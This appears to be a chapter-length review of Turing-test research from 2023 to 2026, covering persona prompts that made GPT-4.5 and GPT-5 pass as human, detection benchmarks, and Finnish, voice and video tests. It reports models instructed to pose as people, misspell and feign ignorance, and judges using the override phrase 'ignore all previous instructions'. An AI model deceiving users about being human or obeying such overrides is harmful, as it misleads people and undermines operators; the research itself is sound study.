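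### Testing GPT-4 against people and ELIZA

Two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, thought that the game left too much uncertain. Players had to show that they were human while judging their partners, and there was no weak program to test whether they were paying attention. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had one player judge and the other answer, limited each game to five minutes, and included ELIZA as the weak program. They recruited volunteers through social media and analysed 4,730 games, of which 793 had a human confederate.

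The volunteers chatted with 45 combinations of model, prompt and a setting for how randomly the model chooses its words. The best, a GPT-4 prompt codenamed Dragon, passed in 49.7% of its 855 games. Confederates passed 66% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and the best version of the older model GPT-3.5 20%. The worst GPT-4 prompt passed 6% of the time, and a prompt from *Human or Not?* passed 21% of the time, though in only 43 games.

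The same model scored 6% with one prompt and 50% with another, so the amount of text it had learned from can't explain the difference. The Dragon prompt told GPT-4 to be young, casual and slightly sassy, to type mostly in lower case, to misspell words, and never to use a full sentence where a word or two would do. It also told the model that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. Eugene Goostman's age and PARRY's paranoia had also excused ignorance, but those programs were covering for a real lack of knowledge, whereas GPT-4 had to hide what it knew. Jones and Bergen often couldn't say why a prompt worked. Dragon was a lightly edited copy of a prompt that reached 39%, and the same words with a less random choice of replies reached only 30%.

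The researchers acknowledged several weaknesses in this first test. The volunteers were unpaid, and some confederates pretended to be machines, which lowered the human pass rate. The software sent more judges to prompts that were already doing well, so results for the weaker ones are based on few games. Trying many prompts and reporting the best one also tends to overstate its performance.

In the second test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) fixed most of these problems. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, recruited 500 paid participants, assigned them to groups at random and let each play only once. They used one prompt, adapted from Dragon.

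| Partner | Pass rate in the 2023 test | Pass rate in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Confederates | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

Three of the four results were nearly the same both times, so GPT-4's success in 2023 was not a fluke of trying many prompts. Only GPT-3.5's result changed much, and its jump to 50% is hard to explain because the judges, the details of the prompt and probably the version of the model had all changed. A pass rate therefore describes a particular set-up as well as a model.

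Judges in 2024 mostly cited their partner's writing style (43% of reasons) or social and emotional qualities such as humour (24%) to explain their verdicts. Only 10% of reasons concerned knowledge or reasoning. But judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for all judges. Small talk was the most common approach and the one the models had been trained on most.

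### What a two-party result can show

In 2024, Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as having passed the Turing test because its pass rate was not significantly different from 50%. ELIZA's pass rate was 22%, which suggests that the judges were not guessing at random, since they would then have accepted it about half the time.

But a program's pass rate in a two-party test has to be compared with that of the human confederates, because both fall when judges grow suspicious. In the 2023 test, volunteers who met several programs in a row began to assume that the next partner was a program too, so Jones and Bergen had to discard 2,104 games. In 2024, judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and the confederates 67% of the time.

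The gap can be turned into a rough forecast for a three-party test. Suppose that a judge talks to a program and a person, decides about each separately, picks whichever one seemed human, and tosses a coin if both or neither did. If *p* is the program's pass rate and *h* the confederates', the judge will pick the program with probability

p(1 − h) + ½[ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)] = ½ + ½(p − h)

The first term covers the cases where only the program seemed human, and the second covers the ties. This gives 50% + ½(54% − 67%), or about 44%, for GPT-4 in 2024, about 42% for the 2023 test and 34% for *Human or Not?*. GPT-4 was hard to spot, but these results suggest that a judge comparing it directly with a person would still have done better than chance.

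The size of the gap in 2024 is somewhat uncertain because each group had only about 100 chats. Jones and Bergen report a significant difference between GPT-4 and the confederates (p = 0.017), though a simple test on the published percentages gives about 0.06. The 2023 gap of 16 points is much more certain because it comes from more than 1,600 games.

The forecast also assumes that seeing two partners at once doesn't help the judge, but it probably does. The formula gives about 28% for ELIZA, which got 23% in Jones and Bergen's later three-party test.

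## Programs that pass the three-party test, 2025 and 2026

GPT-4's results in two-party tests suggested a pass rate of about 44% in a three-party test, a little below chance. Jones and Bergen then ran a three-party test. In the two earlier ones they knew of, which used older language models, judges had identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games. The journal version, published in May 2026, adds a longer test with a newer model.

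### Two groups of judges

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a confederate. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a confederate and one with a program, and typed the first message in each. The two sides of each chat then took turns sending messages of at most 300 characters. After five minutes, or earlier if they felt ready, the judges chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

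The programs were GPT-4.5, the largest version of Meta's LLaMa-3.1, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. The language models played with one of two prompts. The bare prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. It also included the instructions the human players read, a description of the chat window, recent news, and local details such as the pay rate or the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

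Jones and Bergen chose this persona, and the two models that played it, after trying five prompts on seven models. In their 2023 test, trying many combinations had probably inflated the best one's score. This time they retested the best combinations on new judges and registered their hypotheses in advance, so the selection should not have inflated the results. Each judge also talked to a given persona program only once, so they could not learn to recognise it.

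| Program | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Bare | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Bare | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Bare | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was again included to check that the judges were trying, and they correctly identified the person in more than three quarters of its games.

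Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. That rule is lenient when there are few games, because small samples rarely give significant results. With a persona, LLaMa won 45% of 108 games with undergraduate judges. A program with a true win rate of 40% would still pass about a third of the time over that many games, so LLaMa's result is weak evidence that it matched the students. Without a persona, LLaMa failed badly with the undergraduates but passed on Prolific by the same rule, winning 47% of 70 games.

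GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on this rule. It won 185 of its 254 games with the persona, which puts its true win rate between about 67% and 78%, far above chance.

The undergraduates were better judges of every program. They shared a campus with the confederates and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. They also asked more questions about logic and maths, while the Prolific judges asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But the choice of questions does not seem to explain the difference, because for all but one type of question, undergraduates were right more often than Prolific judges who asked the same type. The undergraduates still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student most of the time.

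### Fifteen minutes

Turing suggested five minutes of questioning, but in a conversation of eight messages the judge types only about four. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes and judges could not stop early. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona.

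Judges chose GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again, and GPT-5's lead over the people was borderline statistically significant.

GPT-5 scored 59%, lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, but the model and the length of the game both changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either one. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison because the judges came from Prolific and the type of persona was the same at both lengths. It scored 65% in five-minute games and 56% in 15-minute games, but with samples of about 150 games, that gap could easily be chance. Within the five-minute study, judges were more accurate about LLaMa in games that ran longer, which hints that longer games help judges. In the 15-minute study, though, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

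Brian Christian guessed in 2011 that people would easily win a five-hour test, and a 15-minute test can't show whether he was right. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours. They also suggest expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback, none of which their own study used.

Strict turn-taking may also have helped the programs. Christian did well as a confederate in 2009 largely by interrupting, which these players could not do. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues tried a looser format in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), with 17 people and 19 language models chatting under false names in rooms of four. After three minutes everyone, including the programs, had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many there were. The participants still sometimes mistook models for people, but 17 people are too few to show whether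 group chat is harder for a program than a paired test.

### Manner and quantity

Because it used two prompts, this study is unusually useful for judging the old diagnosis that chatbots had too little conversation to learn from. GPT-4.5's pass rate was 36% without the persona and 73% with it, and LLaMa's rose from 38% to 56%. Neither model received any more training between the two conditions, only written instructions about what sort of person to be.

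GPT-4o had learned from an enormous amount of text, but with the bare prompt it did no better than ELIZA, which had learned from none. In an earlier two-party test by Jones, Bergen and others, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it had a persona to play. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but the 56-point gap between GPT-4o's scores is hard to explain by the format alone.

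GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. With the groups combined, it led by 12 points. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good, so training on so much text probably did give GPT-4.5 some advantage, though a small one for a model that could discuss almost anything.

These models had enough to say but sounded wrong because of how they said it, and training on more conversation of the same kind might not have changed that. The facts they lacked about the day's news or the college timetable were few enough to fit in the prompt.

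The amount of training text still mattered, because a persona prompt only helps a program that can act on it. ELIZA could not have followed an instruction to be an introverted young person who likes the internet. A programmer would have had to write that person's replies, as Hutchens did for HeX and Levy's team did for Catherine, and those programs had a personality but too few replies. A model can play the character because it was trained on a great deal of text written by such people. Jones and Bergen found that questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective that judges could ask. They point out that the training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

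It is less clear why the models don't adopt the right manner without a persona prompt. One possible cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant, since it rewards the polite, complete and well-informed answers that a judge expects from a machine. Jones and Bergen did not compare a model before and after this training, so their results can't confirm this explanation. They say only that developers could train a model to behave like the persona without a prompt.

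In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen offers a different view, that the models can seem human but are less good at working out how to do so. The results with the bare prompt give this view some support. That prompt described the game, the goal and what the other players knew, but left the models to choose their own behaviour, and they chose badly. Assistant training could still be the cause, if it made one way of talking so habitual that a general instruction was not enough to shift it.

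Jones and Bergen also argue that needing a prompt doesn't disqualify the models, since every program needs instructions from somebody and ELIZA's script consisted entirely of instructions. This seems right as far as the test goes. The people who ran Eugene Goostman were allowed to give it a persona that included a pet guinea pig. But when a researcher selects a prompt to help a model pass, some of the knowledge of how to pass comes from the researcher.

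### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges who set sums, chess problems and sonnets. In the five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking what their partners had done that day or what they did for a living. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the partner was human in 19% and tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the look of the chat window, in 13%. Only 12% of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning. (The figures add up to more than 100% because many judges did several of these things.)

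The most effective questions were less common. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters or nonsense words, or used a known trick for overriding a model's prompt, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that nonsense may work because it takes a model outside the conversations it learned from, or because the people who thought of typing it may have been better judges. The first Loebner contest banned gibberish and trickery, so its rules would have excluded both methods.

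Judges most often explained their verdicts by writing style (27% of reasons), such as a typo or a "humanly" choice of words, and then by how the conversation went (23%), such as whether a partner kept avoiding questions. Many could cite only a feeling. One judge was 87% sure that GPT-4.5 was the person because it "had human vibes", while the real person "had human imitation vibes".

Judges' verdicts were more often accurate when they were based on how directly a partner dealt with questions or on what the partner didn't know. Programs tended to answer a question with one of their own. One judge correctly identified a partner as human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". In 1991 a judge wrongly decided that Cynthia Clay was a computer because she knew too much Shakespeare, but by 2025 the same reasoning was sound because the programs did know more than any person.

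Jones and Bergen asked the judges about their age, their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots, but none of these predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups.

### How a program can beat real people

Jones and Bergen explain that judges could choose a program over a real person 73% of the time because judges have no direct way to measure humanness. A judge compares each partner with his own ideas of how people type and how machines type, and a program can fit the first idea and avoid the second better than a particular person does.

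Judges picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human in 23% of games. Some chose it because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One said that the partner was sarcastic, and another didn't think AI would be so rude. In one game the real person came across as unpleasant, and the judge picked ELIZA with 87% confidence, writing, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." In 1991 people expected a computer to type perfectly and know everything. By 2025 judges also expected it to be polite and helpful, so ELIZA's rudeness made it seem human to some of them.

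If each judge privately scored both partners on how human they seemed and picked the higher one, and GPT-4.5 always got the same score, a 73% pass rate would mean that about 73% of the confederates scored lower. The model only had to beat the people it was paired with, who were students earning course credit and online workers. They got no coaching, and most had no reason to try very hard. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as the model if they had been told, as it was, to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Christian, who prepared for months to seem human in 2009, would presumably have been a harder opponent.

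One could object that GPT-4.5 failed, since judges who choose a program as the human 73% of the time can evidently tell it from a person, even if they mislabel the two. Jones and Bergen answer that real people differ in this way too. If two people replaced the program and the confederate, judges would often pick one of them more than half the time because of personality or writing style, and nobody would say that person had failed to be human. This answers the objection to calling the result a pass, but it doesn't make the program indistinguishable from a person.

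Another complaint about the persona is that it lets models pass by superficial tricks, with slang and lower-case typing hiding the machine as Goostman's age and poor English did, so that passing reveals little about the model. The judges' reasons give this some support, since they mentioned style most often. Jones and Bergen reply that every verdict is a direct comparison with a real person, so a program must seem more human than half of the people it meets to reach 50%. They conclude that a model may fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed by superficial means alone.

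The reply is too strong, because if judges decide mainly on style, a program with the right style could win half its games that way. Comparing the programs gives a better answer. ELIZA had the advantage of not sounding like an assistant, but it could not follow a conversation, and it won 23% of its games. GPT-4o could follow a conversation but sounded like an assistant, and it won 21%. Only the models that could follow a conversation without sounding like an assistant won more than 50%. The slang was a trick, but it required a program that could talk sensibly in slang for 15 minutes.

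The complaint is fairer if it is about intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that in 1950 intelligence was the most obvious thing machines lacked. Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. Judges already expected a machine to be capable of the reasoning Turing had in mind.

### Differences that the judges missed

Judges may fail to pick the human because the program's messages contain nothing that gives it away, in which case no judge could do better, or because the messages contain plenty of clues that the judges miss or misinterpret. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and point out that an ordinary Turing test gives the same result for both. One way to tell them apart is to give the same text to a different judge.

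In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, used transcripts from the five-minute games to test programs as judges. They left out the shortest conversations and kept 557 games. For each game, a program received both conversations and had to say which was between two people. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games, averaged over all the programs they had talked to.

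| Judge | All games | Bare prompt or none | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | little change | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero is a commercial program for detecting machine-written text. It uses the probability of each word given the words before it, which language models learn to predict. Models mostly choose likely words, so a text with few unlikely words probably came from one. The persona changed the character, spelling and slang but evidently did not remove this pattern. GPTZero identified the machine about nine times out of ten, using evidence in the transcripts that the human judges had missed.

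The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with no special training for the task, read the conversations and judged which participant was human. They were nearly perfect when the program had no persona, but only a little better than guessing when it had one. The persona instructions that fooled people therefore also worked on much newer models, which suggests that the models, like the people, were judging by things such as tone and manner.

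GPTZero had the opposite weakness, with an accuracy of 59% on ELIZA, which Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. Hager and colleagues think GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's sentences himself, which helps explain why they look human to a program that checks word probabilities.

The comparison with the human judges is somewhat unfair. The human judges had a few minutes to type questions and decide, while the judging programs could read both finished conversations. These programs were also newer than the ones they judged, and may have been trained on similar text. The persona was always the same. A detector that works on 2025 models playing a shy student might do worse on a model trained to avoid detection.

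In the same benchmark, smaller and older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4 did no better than chance as judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. This is far below half, which suggests that these chatbots called almost everyone human.

Zhao and colleagues used much shorter texts and far more people. They took answers to questions about the *Strange Stories*, short tales about lies, irony and misunderstandings that psychologists use to test how well people understand what others are thinking. They paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same question, and kept only correct answers so that mistakes wouldn't reveal which answer was the AI's. Then 3,824 people each read one pair. Half had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5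 also judged pairs, and each model saw only the pairs that included its own answers.

The table gives each group's sensitivity, which measures how well judges tell the two sources apart, regardless of any tendency to choose the first or second answer. A score of 0 is what guessing would produce, and a negative score means judges chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. With so few verdicts on each pair, the highest possible score was about 2.6.

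| Judges | AI answers by | Told to find the AI | Told to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to spot than GPT-4's. Their score of 0.27 corresponds to picking the human answer roughly 56% of the time. When GPT-5 was the judge, it was right about 90% of the time.

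To find out how much evidence the answers contained about who wrote them, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 12 features such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It separated people's answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones but still clearly different.

Human judges mostly missed a change in the signs of a machine-written answer. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer especially long, and the signs were now dense punctuation and a lack of typos, but many judges kept relying on length. People who often used chatbots relied less on length and were better at finding the AI answer, but they were no better at finding the human one. When GPT-4 was the judge and had to find the human answer, it chose the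 longer one and so was usually wrong.

GPT-5 judged well, but its explanations did not match its choices. It listed an analytical tone and a lot of detail as signs of AI, but treated both as signs of a person when choosing. People judged less well, but their explanations matched their choices better.

This study provides less evidence about conversation than its name suggests. Nobody asked the models to imitate a person, the judges could not ask questions, and each judge made a single decision about a paragraph or so. It does show that a detection rate can fall both because the machine's text has become more like people's and because the judges are still looking for the previous model's faults.

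### Conversation among six tasks

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (a different team from the one that made Persona-Chat) published the largest of these follow-ups, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They gave six tasks to 636 people and 37 AI systems. Three were language tasks (writing image captions, associating words and holding a conversation) and three were vision tasks, such as naming the main colour in a scene. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell the human answers from the AI ones in 72,191 tests.

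In the conversation task, human judges correctly labelled 47% of the AI exchanges as AI and took the other 53% for human. The 53% is hard to interpret without the rate at which they judged real people's exchanges to be human. It is also an average over systems of very different ability, from GPT-3 and Facebook's Blender to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so it doesn't show how well any one of them did.

In most of these tests, the judge read a fixed conversation and could not ask anything, so Zhang and colleagues call them "Turing-like". Colby's psychiatrists had also worked from fixed transcripts when they judged PARRY. Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller live test, in which judges could question a person and a program. The judges told GPT-3.5 from the person every time, but they no longer did so when the program was a version of Meta's LLaMA-3 with its safeguards disabled.

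The live result bears on the question of assistant training because removing a model's safeguards also removes some of its assistant behavior, such as refusals. Players of *Human or Not?* had already found that making requests an AI would refuse was a good way to expose one. But LLaMA-3 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so only a comparison of the same model with and without its safeguards would show how much they matter.

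The AI judges did better than people in most tasks. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, which describes an earlier version of the study, an AI judge recognised machine-made word associations 91% of the time, against 47% for people. But most of the AI judges were simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, while the people had no training. In one experiment the researchers gave people feedback and retrained a classifier on only as many examples as the people had seen. People then did better at the colour task, while the classifier kept its lead in naming objects and predicting where somebody would look. Some of the machines' advantage therefore came from practice, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding about people who use chatbots often.

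Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on standard AI benchmarks. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4o without a persona was judged human 21% of the time.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from an imitation game in which language models replaced the people. A model acting as judge talks to a hidden partner and decides whether the partner is another copy of the judge's own model or a different model imitating it. The imitator passes if the judge is right no more than half the time, give or take a small margin. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude judge accused its partner of giving theatrical answers, the partner admitted it, and the judge took the admission as a sign of a genuine Claude.

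The scores from this game rank nine models in much the same order as standard benchmarks do. The difference from Turing tests with human judges probably lies in the questions. Judges in Mitropolsky and colleagues' games asked about science and logic more often than human judges do, and a weak model can't fake the answers. Human judges mostly asked how their partner's day was going, which a model can answer without being very capable.

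## Where recorded conversation is still scarce

Nearly every program that judges have mistaken for a person wrote in English, which has far more training text than any other language. If chatbots once sounded wrong because they had too little conversation to learn from, today's models should still sound wrong wherever suitable recordings are rare. Finnish, for example, has much less text than English. Few recordings keep two speakers' voices separate, and even fewer also show their faces. Even ten years of one person's conversation is a tiny fraction of a language model's training data.

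### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish. They preregistered the prediction that judges would spot the model more often than chance, partly because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and published Finnish differs a good deal from spoken Finnish. Finns also use AI more than most Europeans, so they are probably more familiar with how it writes. And in earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

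The researchers recruited people through Tampere University in May 2026, and 36 finished the game. Each person judged one game while answering questions in another. The judge sent each question to both a person and ChatGPT 5.2 and saw the two answers at the same time. The judge then picked the answer they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions on average.

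The final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16. In the other three, judges gave the lowest confidence rating, which Segersven and Henttonen counted as undecided. If those three had split evenly, the model would have won about 49% of its games.

Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance. This rule, which Jones and Bergen also used in their English tests, is lenient, especially with only 36 games. If judges could pick out the model 65% of the time, a test this small would fail to detect this about half the time. The test also had no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges were trying, though their written reasons suggest they were.

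Segersven and Henttonen sorted those reasons into five kinds. They scored each kind by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. Guessing would score about 0, and a perfect record would score 1.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts after single questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
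| Language | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The sorting is rough, since the two researchers at first disagreed about 39% of the verdicts. Still, judges who relied on language were wrong about 20 more times than they were right. In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders got the local way of speaking slightly wrong.

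The judges' main mistake was to think that a machine couldn't write colloquial Finnish. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a person in 23 verdicts, of which two were right, 15 wrong and six undecided. In one game, a judge asked what advice each partner would give their ten-year-old self. One partner said to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, used "mee", the spoken form of the Finnish verb for "go", and left out a comma. The judge took the second partner for the human because of the answer's style, although the first answer was more specific.

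Segersven and Henttonen had expected spoken Finnish to be the model's weak point because so little of it is in print, but the model wrote it well enough to mislead people who speak it every day. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven ran with a different colleague, a model used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt instead of writing one themselves. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. It also included instructions to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The persona is much like the one Jones and Bergen found by trying several prompts. Bergen had suggested that models can seem human but are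 less good at working out how. The Finnish prompt is some evidence against this, at least when someone asks the model to plan in advance.

The researchers added one instruction, to write about as much as the human had in answer to the same question. This removed length as a clue, which judges often use, but it also gave the model information about its rival that no human player had. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the instruction may have helped the model, and they don't know how much.

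The test can't show how much the smaller supply of Finnish text hurt the model, because nobody played in English under the same rules. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games in English, but that test used a different model, different judges and a different format. The Finnish result makes a very large handicap unlikely, since the 95% interval for the model's pass rate in Finnish is about 33% to 65%, and ELIZA won only 17% to 23% of its games in English.

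Finnish text is scarce only by comparison with English. Billions of words of it are online, more than Vinyals and Le's network was trained on in English. A model may not need to learn everything separately in each language. If it has learned from English how a bored student avoids a question, it may need only enough Finnish to do the same in Finnish.

### Two people talking at once

Partners in the text tests mostly took turns, but in speech people say "mm-hm" while somebody else is talking, begin an answer before the question is over, and interrupt. Brian Christian imitated this in 2009 by typing over his judges, and it helped him seem human. Engineers call a system that can listen and speak at the same time full-duplex.

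Most voice assistants have instead used three programs in turn. One turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another reads it aloud. The assistant usually waits for a silence before it replies, so it may interrupt someone who has only paused to think. It also loses the speaker's tone of voice, because the language model receives only the words. Such a model could not learn much about timing from recordings of people interrupting each other, since the transcripts leave most of it out.

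A full-duplex model works in slices of a fraction of a second. In each slice it receives the sound of the other person and must produce its own sound, which is often silence. To train it, developers need to know what one speaker heard and did at each moment of a real conversation, and a recording with each speaker on a separate track contains this information. Each recording also provides two training examples, because the model can learn to play either speaker.

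An ordinary recording combines all the speakers' voices into a single stream of sound. If Ben says "mm-hm" while Anna is describing her holiday, a model trained on the recording gets what seems to be one person breaking off mid-sentence to agree with herself. Software can estimate who is speaking when, but it is least reliable where voices overlap, and those moments are the most important for the model to learn from.

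Podcasts, films and broadcasts mostly reach the public as mixed sound. The main collections with a separate track for each speaker consist of telephone calls between volunteers. The Fisher corpus, from the early 2000s, has just under 2,000 hours of them in English, and the older Switchboard corpus has about 260. At 150 words a minute, Fisher contains about 18 million words. The chatbot Meena was trained on more than 2,000 times as many words.

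Developers have supplemented these recordings by training models mostly on other audio. Kyutai, a French laboratory, released the full-duplex model Moshi in 2024. It first trained Moshi on about seven million hours of audio, mostly with the speakers mixed together, then on recordings that software had split by speaker, and then on the Fisher calls. Finally, it added about 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation, which a language model wrote and speech software read aloud. PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA released in 2026, also combines Fisher calls with synthetic conversations.

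Blender's developers had used a similar method for text. But synthetic speech contains only the overlaps and hesitations that its makers thought to include, so it misses the ones nobody would think of, which recordings of real people were meant to capture.

In *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), Nuance Labs, which makes full-duplex models, measured how closely different systems match people's timing. The company took 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations and compared when each system began to answer with when the original speaker had. Its own model's timing overlapped the person's 89% of the time, versus 35% for the next closest system.

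This is a better measure than average speed because people answer some questions at once and take a second or two over others. A program that always replies after a fifth of a second is fast but doesn't sound like a person. According to Nuance Labs, open models such as Moshi and PersonaPlex are tuned to answer quickly, while commercial products such as Gemini Live take longer, probably to avoid cutting people off. The comparison may favour Nuance Labs' model, because the company's own recordings are likely to resemble the ones the model learned from. It also covers only when a reply starts, not whether the reply is correct.

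### A minute on video

Video recordings that capture both speakers' faces, gestures and eye contact are rarer still. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB*, which tests programs that converse by video, consists of 237 clips from real video calls between two people. The clips cover 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour, such as looking away, pausing and nodding along. Leading systems failed in two main ways. Some described the user's appearance instead of talking to them, and others ignored what the video showed.

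On 1 October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced a video model. Tavus' *Griffin* (2026) reports that 48% of the people who talked to the model for a minute thought it was a real person, and calls it the first model to pass a real-time video Turing test. Earlier systems, including the company's own, had reached 2% at most.

DeepTech's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026) describes how Tavus tested the preview version, Griffin-Lite. The company recruited people from an independent research platform and told them they would have a one-minute video call with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards it asked them questions about their partner, leaving until last whether it had occurred to them that the partner might not be a real person. Of the 54 people who talked to Griffin-Lite, 26 believed it was real, compared with one of the 41 who talked to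 the previous system.

The improvement is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval is about 35% to 61% for Griffin-Lite and about 0.4% to 13% for the previous system. Tavus attributes the gain to a change of design. The previous system was a relay, while Griffin takes in sound and video together and decides several times in each exchange whether to speak, listen, nod along, give way or stay quiet. According to DeepTech, it makes each decision in less than a second.

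The claim to have passed a Turing test is much weaker. The participants had no reason to look for a machine because they thought they were meeting another participant, much as Colby's psychiatrists thought they were interviewing a patient. A program can fail in more ways on a video call than in a text chat, but one minute of talk about pleasant plans with an unsuspecting person is an easy version of the test. Even so, about half of the participants became suspicious, most of them within the first 20 seconds.

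Tavus also ran no comparison calls with real people, so nobody knows what a good score would be. In the *Human or Not?* text game, players judged real people to be human 73% of the time, even though they knew that many partners were programs. The rate would probably be higher among people who expect a human and see one on video. If real people had scored 90% in the Tavus test, the rough formula for turning two-party results into a three-party forecast would give Griffin-Lite about 29%, far below chance.

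In a separate comparison on NVIDIA's video clips, a language model scored Griffin-Lite 3.83 out of 5 for its behaviour in conversation, against 3.92 for the people in the original calls and 2.80 for the next best system. Griffin-Lite scored higher than the people on emotional response, 4.40 to 4.14, which suggests that the scores measure something other than how human the behaviour is. Its nonverbal behaviour was less appropriate than theirs. It also typically took 1.9 seconds to respond, against about 0.9 for a person, and a judge could use that delay to identify it as a machine.

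Tavus has given Griffin-Lite only to a few trusted testers because people could easily mistake it for a person. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required systems that talk directly with people to disclose that they are AI, and the company says it is building that disclosure in.

### One particular person

Griffin needs about ten seconds of audio to copy a person's voice and one photograph to copy their appearance. Copying what the person would say takes far more material, which only that person can supply.

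Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, turned this into a test called the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats with two hidden partners, one someone the judge knows and the other an impersonator of that person, and has to decide which is which. All three write in the same chat room for up to ten minutes.

The judge could easily tell the partner from the impersonator by asking what the partner gave them for their last birthday. The researchers therefore set a topic for each round, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and threatened to disqualify anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. These rules protect the impersonator much as the rules of the first Loebner contest protected the programs.

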